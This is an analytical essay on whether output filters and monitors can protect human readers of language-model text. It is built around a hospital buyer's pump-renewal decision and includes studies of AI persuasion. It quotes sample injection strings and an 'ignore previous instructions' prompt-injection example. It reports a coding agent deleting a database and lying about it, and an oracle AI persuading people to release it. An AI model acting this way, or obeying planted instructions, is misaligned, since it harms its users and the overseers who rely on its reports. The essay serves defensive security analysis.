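# Can output-side controls work when the reader of AI output is a human?

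## What "untrusted output" means in software

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. When companies build these models into other software, the text may go to another program, such as a database that searches with it, a browser that displays it, or a script that runs it. It may also go to a person, who reads it and makes a decision. A "downstream consumer" is any program or person that receives the output and acts on it.

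Security engineers have long treated data that reaches a program from outside as untrusted input, meaning data that may be wrong or hostile and that the program therefore checks or neutralises before use. They now apply the same rule to what a language model produces. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, an entry in a ranked list of risks from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), tells developers to treat the model "as any other user". Such checks are output-side controls, meaning measures that take effect after a model has produced its output and before that output has its own effect. These controls can be very good when the output goes to a program, and we can say exactly why, but their quality and the reasons for it are much less clear when the output goes to a person.

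Suppose a hospital buyer has to decide whether to renew a contract for infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and fluids to patients at a set rate. Inspectors have recorded five favourable findings about the pumps and seven unfavourable ones. A language model summarises the inspection reports, the hospital's purchasing system shows the summary on a web page, and the buyer decides from that page without opening the reports.

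### Why the output may be wrong or hostile

The model may simply make a mistake. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* describes hallucination, in which a model fills gaps in its training data with content that looks accurate but has no basis. Air Canada lost a lawsuit after its chatbot misinformed travellers, and ChatGPT has invented legal cases that caused trouble in court. Neither case needed an attacker, but attackers can exploit such errors. For example, coding assistants sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist, and an attacker who learns which names come up often can publish malicious packages under them. In the hospital, the model might write in a summary that the pump's alarm passed inspection when it had failed.

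Somebody may also have planted instructions in a document that the model reads, which is called prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This can work because the model has no internal boundary between the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's data, and predicts the next piece of text from both. A pump supplier could try the same thing with a hidden line in a document it submits to the inspectors. Anyone who can write part of what a model reads can therefore influence its output, which is why OWASP compares passing on unchecked output to giving users indirect access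 to functions of the system.

The remaining possibility is a model that works towards something its user does not want, with no outsider involved. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives an example from the software company Replit, whose coding agent (a model that acts through tools as well as writing text) made up a maintenance task and deleted a production database. Jason Lemkin, who owned the database, said that the agent then hid the deletion and lied about it. This is rather weak evidence of a hidden aim, since an imaginary maintenance task looks a lot like ordinary hallucination. But applications also routinely give models instructions that users never see, which can cause the same problem. SC Media, a security trade publication, lists system prompts and developer instructions among this "hidden context". If the pump manufacturer supplied the summarising tool, it could instruct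 the model to win renewals, and the buyer would have no way of knowing.

A program that receives the text does not have to determine which of these things happened, because the usual defences work the same way against an accident and an attack.

### A database query

SQL is the language in which programs put questions to databases. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* uses the example of a program that looks up a customer's account balance by gluing a name from outside onto a fixed piece of SQL. With quotation marks around the name, as SQL requires for text, the gluing looks like this:

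```
"SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = '" + name + "'"
```

If the name is `tom`, the database returns Tom's balance. Now suppose that a model has extracted the name from an email, and that what it extracted is `tom' or '1'='1`. The program builds this command:

```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom' or '1'='1'
```

The quotation mark after `tom` closes the name early, and everything after it becomes part of the command. The database now looks for rows where the name is `tom` or where 1 equals 1. Since 1 always equals 1, it returns everybody's balance.

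The safe version is a parameterised query:

```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?
```

Here the developer writes the whole command in advance, with a question mark where the value will go, and the program supplies the name separately. The command's structure, one comparison on one column of one table, is fixed before the name arrives, so the name cannot act as SQL. The database searches for a customer whose name is literally `tom' or '1'='1`, quotation marks included, and presumably finds nobody.

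Escaping is an older method, in which the program marks each dangerous character so that the database reads it as ordinary text. OWASP strongly discourages relying on it for SQL, because the details differ between databases and escaping is not guaranteed to stop every injection. Parameters are also limited, because a question mark can stand for a value but not for a table name. Where a table name has to vary, the cheat sheet recommends picking it from a short list in the program's own code.

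Parameters also give no protection when the model writes the whole query. In one scenario from OWASP's entry on output handling, a user asks a chat feature to delete all the tables in a database. The model writes a valid command, with no stray quotation mark to catch. Limiting the database account's permissions helps in this case, because an account that can only read data cannot delete anything.

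### A web page

The hospital's purchasing system has a similar problem when it displays the summary. Web pages are written in HTML, which mixes text for the reader with tags in angle brackets that tell the browser what to do. Suppose that a planted instruction has led the model to produce this:

```
Alarm test passed.<script>sendCookies()</script>
```

If the system pastes the text into the page as it stands, the browser shows the first three words and runs the rest as a program, with access to the buyer's logged-in session. Engineers call this cross-site scripting. The remedy here is escaping, which works much better for HTML text than for SQL. Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Data Characters* gives the three replacements needed to turn plain text into HTML: `&` becomes `&amp;`, `<` becomes `&lt;` and `>` becomes `&gt;`. The summary then reaches the browser in this form:

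```
Alarm test passed.&lt;script&gt;sendCookies()&lt;/script&gt;
```

The rules for reading HTML explain why this version cannot run. In the draft standard from W3C (2011), one of the web's standards bodies, a browser reading ordinary text is in the "data state" and takes one character at a time. A `<` moves it to the "tag open state", where a tag can begin, and an `&` moves it to a state for decoding character references. Apart from two technical exceptions, the browser treats every other character as text. The escaped summary contains no `<`. When the browser reaches `&lt;`, it decodes the reference, displays a `<` on the page, and continues reading text. It does not treat the decoded character as the start of a tag, so the buyer sees some strange code on the page but none of it runs.

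Escaping is a form of sanitisation, which means changing data so that the program receiving it does not run it as a command. The right escaping depends on where the text will appear, because the characters that are dangerous between two HTML tags differ from those that are dangerous inside a script or a link. OWASP therefore asks for "context-aware" encoding, and its *Cross Site Scripting Prevention Cheat Sheet* warns that no single technique solves the whole problem.

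### What makes these defences work

Both defences depend on a formal grammar. SQL and HTML have exact rules that determine which parts of any string are commands and which are data, and these rules also define the set of dangerous constructs. For example, a developer who puts text between two HTML tags can look up the short list of characters that have a special meaning there.

The defence also needs a point that all output must pass through. One unprotected query or unescaped field is enough for an attacker, so developers prefer tools that apply the protection everywhere by default. For example, the web framework Django stores text as the user entered it and escapes it automatically in page templates, according to security guidance from UT Austin.

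The receiver also has to behave the same way every time. WHATWG's *HTML 5* (2009), another draft of the standard, requires browsers to "act as if they used the following state machine", the same procedure of states and characters that keeps the escaped script from running. A string that is harmless in one conforming browser is therefore harmless in another a few days later, regardless of the buyer's mood or workload.

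Under these conditions nobody has to judge what the text means. The escaping function handles "Alarm test passed" the same way whether the alarm passed or failed, which is a large part of why it is so dependable. Controls that depend on meaning lose this advantage. David C warns against blocking phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword them endlessly.

### What OWASP advises, and where people come in

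OWASP's 2025 entry defines improper output handling as insufficient validation, sanitisation and handling of model output before it goes "downstream to other components and systems". Its advice is mostly the practice described above. Developers should validate what a model sends to internal functions, encode output for its destination, and use parameterised queries whenever model output touches a database. They should also restrict which scripts a web page may run, and log the model's output to spot unusual patterns. Almost all of this concerns programs. The exception is a scenario in which developers download a malicious package whose name a model invented, and the advice there is thorough code review.

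The entry mainly covers people under a category separate from improper output handling, overreliance, which it describes as "overdependence on the accuracy and appropriateness of LLM outputs". Overreliance used to be its own item on the list, OWASP's *LLM09*. In the 2025 edition, that item became misinformation, with overreliance included as "a related issue" in which users trust a model's text too much and fail to verify it. A stricter definition is more useful for judging controls, under which overreliance means following a system when it is wrong and the person would have done better alone. A buyer who skips verification but happens to receive an accurate summary has not overrelied in this sense.

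OWASP's remedies for misinformation include technical work to make the model more accurate and automatic validation of important outputs. On the human side, OWASP recommends encouraging users to cross-check, training reviewers, labelling AI-generated content and explaining the system's limits. These measures may all be sensible, but unlike a parameterised query, none of them comes with a reason why it must work.

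In the current edition of the list, which OWASP (2026) published in August, improper output handling fell from fifth place to tenth, while misinformation rose from ninth to seventh. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an analysis by a security vendor, a vote among practitioners made up three-quarters of the weight in the ranking and incident data made up the rest. The incident data covered 7,714 real cases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote and the incident data differed most on misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident data.

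The fall of improper output handling in OWASP's ranking does not show that the problem has gone away. Invicti reports that the entry's scope grew to cover terminals that obey control codes in a model's text and programs that automatically fetch whatever a model links to. Invicti thinks the entry fell because others became more urgent. It may also have fallen because the fixes are old and well known, so fewer failures reach a public database. OWASP gives that explanation for prompt injection, which kept first place although incident counts alone would have dropped it from the top ten.

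Under the new definition of misinformation, bad output can do damage through a human reader as well as through the program that receives it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the term covers incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading information that seems "credible enough to influence a human decision", an automated workflow or an agent's action.

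OWASP's separate list for AI agents, from December 2025, goes further and includes human trust as a target. Its ninth entry is "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation", which *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a post by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, describes as confident, polished explanations that misled human operators into approving harmful actions. The post cites a named incident for six of the ten entries but not for this one, so it gives little evidence of how often such exploitation happens. In an illustration from Sotiropoulos, an attacker has altered an agent's stored memory. The agent tells a finance operator that a supplier payment is safe because "policy requirements were verified", and the operator approves a fraudulent payment.

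Sanitisation would not have protected that operator, because the false assurance contains no character that a program could mistake for a command. It would not protect the hospital buyer either. Even if the purchasing system escapes the summary correctly and fetches the contract with a parameterised query, the buyer may read that the alarm test passed, accept it without opening the reports, and renew a contract for pumps whose alarms failed.

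## Does the principle carry over to a human reader?

To protect the hospital buyer by checking the text itself, as engineers do when the reader is a program, a designer has to rely on five premises:

1. The output may be wrong or hostile.
2. The reader will act on it.
3. A filter can recognise harmful outputs before the reader sees them.
4. Removing the harmful outputs leaves the useful ones intact.
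5. Readers respond predictably enough for an engineer to design around them.

All five hold for a database that receives its values through a parameterised query. When the reader is a person, the output may still be hostile and the reader may still act on it. But nobody can reliably recognise a harmful summary from its wording alone, and removing the harmful part often removes useful information too.

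### Hostile text, and readers who act on it

Some companies already plant instructions in AI assistants to influence the people who read the answers. Security researchers at Microsoft (2026) spent 60 days reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found about 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to plant a lasting preference in an assistant's memory. The companies hid these prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, so a visitor who clicked for a summary also unknowingly told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. Microsoft illustrates the danger with a hypothetical finance chief who clicks such a button, asks the assistant weeks later to compare cloud suppliers, and commits millions to the one that planted the instruction.

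Microsoft counted attempts, and the effectiveness of those attempts varied between assistants and over time, so we cannot infer from these figures how many purchases the buttons changed. But developers use parameterised queries without waiting for proof that a particular form field has carried an attack. Regular attempts by ordinary companies are enough to justify treating the output as untrusted.

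It is less obvious that a human reader will act on AI output, because a person can ignore it, whereas a database runs any valid command that its permissions allow. Still, people seem to follow advice from models. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised models, cites a 2025 finding by Luettgau and colleagues that people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. These are self-reports, and following good advice does no harm, so the finding only shows that AI output can lead people to act.

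An attacker also does not need every reader to act. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Phishing Defenses* quotes a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) about phishing, the use of fraudulent emails to trick people into clicking a link or handing over information. According to the post, attackers "only need one person to fall for a ruse" to get into a network. In the hospital, one buyer's signature may be enough.

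### Recognising a harmful output

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, work out when a filter can be perfect. They define a guard as a program that inspects each output and either blocks or passes it, and a policy as the set of forbidden outputs. A guard can let no harm through by blocking everything, or lose nothing useful by passing everything. An exact guard does both, because it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one.

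Their central theorem states that, for a model that could in principle produce any finite string of characters, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can correctly determine, in finitely many steps, whether the policy forbids any given string.

For one half of the proof, a guard can run the decision algorithm if there is one. For the other half, suppose there is an exact guard, which may use the prompt as well as the output. To find out whether a string *w* is forbidden, we can try every combination of prompt and random choices until one makes the model produce *w*. The search must end because the model can produce any string. We then give the guard that prompt and *w*. An exact guard blocks *w* exactly when *w* is forbidden, so the search and the guard together form a decision algorithm. If no decision algorithm exists, there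 can be no exact guard either.

When a policy is undecidable, every guard also makes infinitely many mistakes. If a guard made only finitely many, adding a finite list of corrections would turn it into an algorithm that decides the policy, and no such algorithm exists.

Whether a text contains a banned phrase is decidable, because a simple program can check for every phrase on the list in one pass. Such a guard would enforce a ban on "renew today" without error, but it would let through "sign again this afternoon", which means much the same thing.

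Harm that depends on the reader's response is much harder to prevent. Amer and colleagues treat a recipient as a function that turns each message into a sequence of actions, and they forbid every message that leads to a harmful action. They prove that this policy is undecidable for an idealised recipient who carries out any program exactly as instructed. The proof relies on Alan Turing's result from the 1930s that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. For any program, an AI could write the message "Run this program, and if it finishes, approve the payment." The idealised recipient approves the payment only if the program stops. A guard that could always tell harmful messages from harmless ones could therefore determine whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

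Amer and colleagues write that the result "is not a theorem about persuasion". It would apply to a person only if that person could carry out encoded instructions exactly, with unlimited time and memory. No hospital buyer meets these conditions, since people get tired, lose their place and refuse to do things.

The theorem has other limits too. Every real summary has a maximum length, so the forbidden ones form a finite set, and an exact guard exists in principle, if only as an enormous lookup table. The theorem also doesn't establish any average error rate, since the infinitely many mistakes could all fall on strings that the model almost never produces. Amer and colleagues show that for any pattern of ordinary use, some guard blocks everything forbidden and hardly ever blocks anything permitted, though no general method will produce such guards for an undecidable policy.

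Attackers differ from other users because they look for the guard's mistakes. Suppose that one use in a thousand comes from an attacker, that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard one time in ten, and that each success costs £1 million. The expected loss is then at least 0.001 × 0.1 × £1,000,000, or £100 per use, however well the guard works with other users.

The theorem therefore does not rule out a good filter for human readers. The third premise faces a more ordinary but more serious problem, which is that whether a sentence is harmful can depend on facts outside the text. An unescaped script tag from an outside source should never appear in the text of a web page, whatever the page is about, but "Alarm test passed" is harmful only if the alarm failed. Whether that sentence belongs in the forbidden set depends on the inspection reports, what the buyer already knows and what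 the buyer is about to decide, none of which is in the string. Amer and colleagues note that a policy becomes a well-defined set only once someone specifies it, and it is hard to see how anyone could specify "summaries that would lead this buyer to a bad decision".

A designer might try to filter for recognisable signs of manipulation instead. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, give a reason to doubt this would be enough. They ran nine experiments at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, investments and health supplements. One group talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. A second group talked to a model that also had a hidden goal but was not instructed to use those cues and was told not to deceive.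 A third group read one-sided information cards.

In the public policy experiments, 30.3% of responses from the model with manipulative instructions contained such cues, compared with 8.8% from the other model. Both models had more effect than the cards on most measures, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two models. Across these conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs. The cues still matter somewhat, since the model with manipulative instructions did better than the other on one measure in finance and one in health. But a filter that removed all of the cues could leave much of the influence in place.

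### Stopping an action instead of judging a text

Amer and colleagues contrast guards with monitors. A guard checks a text before anyone uses it, while a monitor watches a program as it runs and can stop it before its next action. If transferring money is forbidden, the monitor stops the program whenever its next action would be a transfer and otherwise lets it run. This enforces the rule exactly, even though no guard could determine from the text of an arbitrary program whether it would ever transfer money. The designer has to list the harmful actions in advance, and the monitor has to see every action and be able to stop it.

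This advantage disappears if the violation is the delivery of a text, such as showing the buyer a summary, because the monitor then has to judge the text before letting it through. Amer and colleagues point out that exact enforcement becomes possible again when the violation is something the recipient does afterwards and a monitor observes it. Signing the renewal is such an action, and the hospital's purchasing system could monitor it, for instance by holding every large renewal until a second person signs.

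This helps a lot, but the system cannot forbid all renewals because most are sensible. It could block any renewal where the inspection database records a failed alarm test, but blocking "unwise renewals" would require the same judgement that was too hard for the guard.

David C of the NCSC similarly advises developers of models that use tools to focus on limiting what the system can do, using fixed safeguards that contain no language model, rather than just trying to keep malicious content away from the model.

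### Data, instructions and the buyer

Software engineers often sanitise data instead of blocking it, so that it passes through harmlessly. David C, comparing SQL injection with prompt injection, explains why this works for databases but not for models. In SQL, the database engine executes instructions and stores data or uses it in a query, so a parameterised query can keep the two separate.

Developers can mark which parts of a prompt are data, or train a language model to give instructions priority, but the underlying technology does not distinguish instructions from data. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a component that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority on their behalf.

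The hospital buyer is a deputy in this sense too. The buyer can commit the hospital's money and the supplier cannot, so a dishonest supplier wants to influence how the buyer uses that authority.

People are harder to confuse than models in at least one way. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier on Security, January 2026), Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan imagine a drive-through customer who orders a burger, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. The worker would refuse. They credit instinct, social norms, workplace training and an "interruption reflex" that makes people stop and think when something feels wrong. They considered the models of the time far more gullible than people. But they also describe how con artists get past these defences, usually by building trust slowly. One caller who posed as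 a police officer persuaded restaurant managers to strip-search their employees.

A summary that told the buyer to ignore the purchasing policy and renew today would probably set off the same reflex. But "Alarm test passed" contains no instruction, so a buyer who treats it as data, as a database treats a parameter, will still renew the contract. Databases are also vulnerable to inaccurate data. If a model extracts the wrong customer's name from an email, a parameterised query prevents injection but still returns the wrong customer's balance. Engineers can treat accuracy as a separate problem, but for a human reader it is a large part of the problem, and separating data from instructions does not address it.

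David C also recommends a rule that came out of a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's, so an assistant that reads a stranger's email can do only what the stranger could do. If the hospital applied this rule to people, buyers could no longer sign contracts once they had read anything a supplier had influenced, so the hospital could not buy pumps.

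### What removal costs

Escaping a `<` doesn't change what the reader sees, because the browser still displays the character. Removing harm from prose usually means deleting something, and prose can both help and harm a decision-maker by changing what they do. One cue Akbulut and colleagues looked for was a false sense of urgency. A filter that blocked urgent language would protect the buyer from a supplier's sales pressure, but it would also block a warning such as "stop using these pumps today".

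Amer and colleagues argue that blocking too much can be unsafe. If the policy is undecidable and the model can produce any string, every guard that blocks all forbidden outputs also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. This doesn't show that the lost outputs matter, but they could include a warning or a remedy, so nobody can assume that they don't. Telling users that a filter exists does not tell them what it removed. A buyer who reads a reassuring summary after a filter has deleted the one alarming sentence may well be worse off than with no filter.

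Email filtering involves a similar trade-off. The NCSC's *Phishing attacks* guidance for organisations explains that if every suspicious message goes to a junk folder, users have a lot of mail to sort through and may click on something bad, while blocking the messages outright loses some legitimate mail. The NCSC advises organisations to adjust the rules over time. So a filter can be worth having even though it loses useful content. But mistakes in email filtering are easier to notice, because someone whose invoice disappears will probably ask about it, whereas the buyer may never find out that a filter deleted a sentence from the summary.

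### How predictable readers are

Unlike browsers, people don't follow a published procedure. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons of results in India with those in the UK and the US. Results also varied by subject. The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, where the version without manipulative instructions was less likely than the information cards to strengthen people's existing views. The design of the experiments may partly explain this, since the health cards, which the researchers presented as focus-group reviews, were unusually effective. Still, a control that worked for British readers of investment advice would need to be tested again before an Indian hospital relied on it.

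A designer can reply that protection does not require knowing what each reader will do. The NCSC's guidance gives the example of a financial company with about 4,000 employees that received 1,800 emails carrying malware and posing as urgent invoices. The filter stopped 1,750. Of the 50 that got through, employees ignored or reported 36 and clicked on 14. In 13 of those cases the malware failed to run because the computers were up to date. In the other it installed itself, but the company blocked its attempt to contact its operator and cleaned the machine within a few hours. Nobody had to predict which employees would click, and reports from employees gave the first sign that the attack had passed the filter.

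This example covers one company, which the NCSC chose to show layered defences working. I still think the reply is correct, though limited.

 

The principle is harder to apply when no other safeguard can catch the reader's mistakes. Up-to-date computers stopped most of the attacks that employees let through, but a hospital that signs a bad contract may have no such protection.

The reader's job also differs. The NCSC post quoted by Shostack + Friends Blog argues that, for users, spotting a phish "is not their job". Dave C, who wrote the post according to Infosecurity Magazine, expects technical measures to provide most of the protection but still thinks it worthwhile to train people to spot suspicious links. But judging the evidence about pumps is the buyer's job, so the hospital cannot remove the buyer's judgement from the process in the same way.

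### Letting the model say less

If nobody can reliably sort good prose from bad, a designer can have the model fill in fixed fields, give a number, or choose one of a few options instead of writing prose. Researchers who worry about very powerful AI have studied an extreme version of this idea.

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) concludes that an Oracle AI, which does nothing except answer questions, might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) explains that even a perfectly confined oracle affects the world through its answers, and might use them to trick or persuade people into releasing it. The paper assumes a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape, and has at least one possible output that would eventually get it out.

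A low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list of answers that people have checked in advance, so it cannot write its own message, however persuasive it might be. This resembles OWASP's advice to pick a table name from a short list in the program's own code. An exact guard is also easy to build, because it only has to check that the answer is on the list.

The list has to be short enough to check. An answer of *k* bits allows at most 2^*k* different messages, so one bit allows 2, five allow 32, and ten allow 1,024. A reviewer who spent a minute on each message could check 1,024 in about 17 hours. Twenty bits allow 1,048,576 messages, which would take the same reviewer about two years, working nonstop. The sentence "Alarm test passed." has 18 characters, and at seven bits per character, that length allows 2^126 messages, or nearly 10^38.

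Short answers can also combine into a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine that people are confident any 5-bit message is safe, but want to ask a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each half would be safe, but nobody would have checked the combinations, and the two oracles could each deliver half of a dangerous message. The method is safe only if people can verify the first half and settle that oracle's reward before they ask for the second. A single oracle that cares about its rewards over many questions could do the same. In the hospital, a buyer who asks ten yes-or-no questions about a contract receives ten bits, so a limit on each answer does not limit the whole conversation.

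Checking answers against the list has a more basic weakness for ordinary decisions, which is that a wrong answer can pass. Suppose the model may answer only "renew", "do not renew" or "refer to a specialist". All three answers pass the check because each is correct in some circumstances. The short list keeps out hidden instructions, flattery and long arguments, but a wrong answer can still steer the reader, even if it carries only a single bit of information.

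Giving an answer can also make it come true. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains, an oracle with a lot of freedom in its phrasing may choose wording that turns its prediction into a self-fulfilling prophecy. Limiting the oracle to fixed options removes its control over the wording, but its answer can still affect the outcome. In a simulation by Armstrong and O'Rourke, a company's profit is 70% of what it would have been anyway plus 60% of what the oracle predicts. A company that would have made 6 makes 7.8 if the oracle predicts 6. Similarly, if a model recommends a pump and the hospital trains all its nurses on it, that pump may look like the right choice a year later whether or not it was.

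Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, deals with this by rewarding the system only on random occasions when nobody sees its answer and an automatic process scores it later. This removes the incentive to influence readers and doesn't limit the answer's length. But it changes how designers reward the system, so it is not an output-side control. It also works only for questions that an automatic process can score.

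Fixed fields are probably the most practical version for the hospital. Suppose the form records the alarm test as passed, failed or not tested, and gives the numbers of favourable and unfavourable findings, each from 0 to 12. The form then allows 3 × 13 × 13 = 507 possible messages, or just under nine bits. Nobody needs to check all 507 for hidden persuasion, and the buyer can compare each field with the inspection reports. This fits Armstrong and O'Rourke's advice that the best questions for a low-bandwidth oracle break down into small parts that people can verify one at a time.

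The buyer loses useful detail in return. The form can record that the alarm failed, but not that it failed only on a low battery, or that two inspectors disagreed about the result. It can record seven unfavourable findings without showing whether they concern scratched casings or wrong doses. It also covers only the problems its designer thought of, so if the inspectors found a new kind of fault, the model could not report it. A free-text box would solve that problem, but the model would then be writing prose to the buyer again.

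## How far model text persuades people

A model that writes prose to the buyer can also try to persuade them. In studies, mostly of political opinions, a short conversation with a model often shifts people's views by around ten points on a 100-point scale. Recent models are more persuasive than champion debaters. The models seem to persuade mainly by supplying many facts and arguments, so it is hard to filter out the persuasion without also removing information the reader needs.

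### Persuading, informing, manipulating and deceiving

Persuasion means changing what a person believes or chooses through communication, whether or not the content is true. In their survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) count only intentional attempts to move people "in a specified direction". This helps separate persuading from informing, since someone informing the hospital buyer reports the inspection findings and accepts whatever decision follows, while a persuader wants a particular decision.

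A model that talks someone out of a conspiracy theory is harder to classify as informing or persuading. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief fell by 12.1 points out of 100 when the model argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 points when it argued for it. These conversations count as persuasion because the researchers had fixed the model's conclusion in advance, even though the model used facts to argue against the theories and most of those conversations moved people towards the truth. The researchers also fact-checked the theories and rated 91% false and 2% true, so a model that argued against all of them would occasionally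 talk someone out of a true belief.

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as persuasion that gets around a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Rational persuasion openly gives people relevant facts and sound reasons, and leaves them able to weigh these for themselves. This boundary blurs when there are too many reasons to weigh. If a model makes 37 factual claims in 15 minutes, each may be relevant, but few readers could weigh them all. Some readers will be convinced and others will just give up, and the text doesn't show which happened.

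Akbulut and colleagues treat deception as a form of manipulation in which someone deliberately causes a false belief. Suppose a supplier tells a model to be persuasive and the model invents a failure rate for a rival's pump. The supplier did not ask for a lie, and it is unclear whether the model did anything deliberately. Intent may matter a lot in court, but it makes little difference to an output-side control, which has to deal with the false sentence either way.

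### The main experiments

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, analysed more than 91,000 conversations between UK adults and 19 models on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. On average, their final ratings differed by 9.4 points from those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

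The effects on voting were smaller in the United States than in Canada and Poland. In experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* in December 2025, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), puts the shift at 2 to 3 points out of 100, more than an average political advertisement achieves. Lin's team also tested about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, according to Scientific American. Opposition supporters there moved by up to 10 points, and David Rand, a senior author, said in The Star's *Studies* (2025) that roughly one respondent in ten switched their stated vote. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out.

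The shift reached double digits on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Most Americans had presumably made up their minds about Trump long before the experiment, and had thought much less about psychedelics. A buyer comparing infusion pumps is probably closer to the psychedelics case.

The buyer, however, reads a summary rather than having a conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested this difference by giving some people a 200-word message written by a model. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5, so the message alone shifted attitudes by about 7 points in both cases. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, 2025) also found that written messages changed attitudes, including on polarised policies such as a ban on assault weapons. Argyle, Busby and colleagues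 (*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, 2025) found that interaction was not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Static text therefore clearly persuades people, but it is uncertain whether conversation persuades them more.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with skilled human persuaders. Participants discussed UK policies by text without being told whether the other party was human. One group of persuaders came from the top tenth of a tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another consisted of 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The persuaders also included 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm.

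| Human persuaders | Shift against control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's top performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

During eight hours of coaching, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their conversations had persuaded the other person, and read what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards, they made about 50% more factual claims per conversation, but their improvement in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. When the researchers estimated a separate effect for each human persuader, none exceeded the AI's average.

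### What makes a model persuasive

Larger models were more persuasive in the 2025 experiments, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that using ten times as much computing power for training made a model only about 1.6 points more persuasive. Training after the initial stage mattered more. OpenAI trained two versions of GPT-4o differently after that stage, and their persuasiveness differed by 3.5 points, even though they were thought to be the same size.

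The researchers also optimised models for persuasion. They used 56,283 conversations to train a separate "reward model" to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made open models, which anyone can download and modify, 2.3 points more persuasive on average. One small model rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A pump supplier would therefore not need the resources of a large AI company to build a persuasive summarising tool.

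Models were also more persuasive when told to concentrate on facts and evidence, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when told only to be as persuasive as they could. Some techniques from political psychology, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than that basic instruction. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point, but the evidence on tailoring is mixed. Noels and colleagues describe live debates in which GPT-4 matched human opponents, then beat them once it had some personal information about the people it was persuading.

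Most of these results fit the explanation that models persuade by making many factual claims. In the 2025 experiments, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of additional persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues tested the idea more directly in the 2026 comparison with experts. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds, so the researchers made some models write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters. The number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

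This experiment changed length and speed together, so it cannot show which of them mattered, or that the claims themselves persuaded people. But across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

### Accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search check 466,769 of the claims, and it rated 81% as accurate. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

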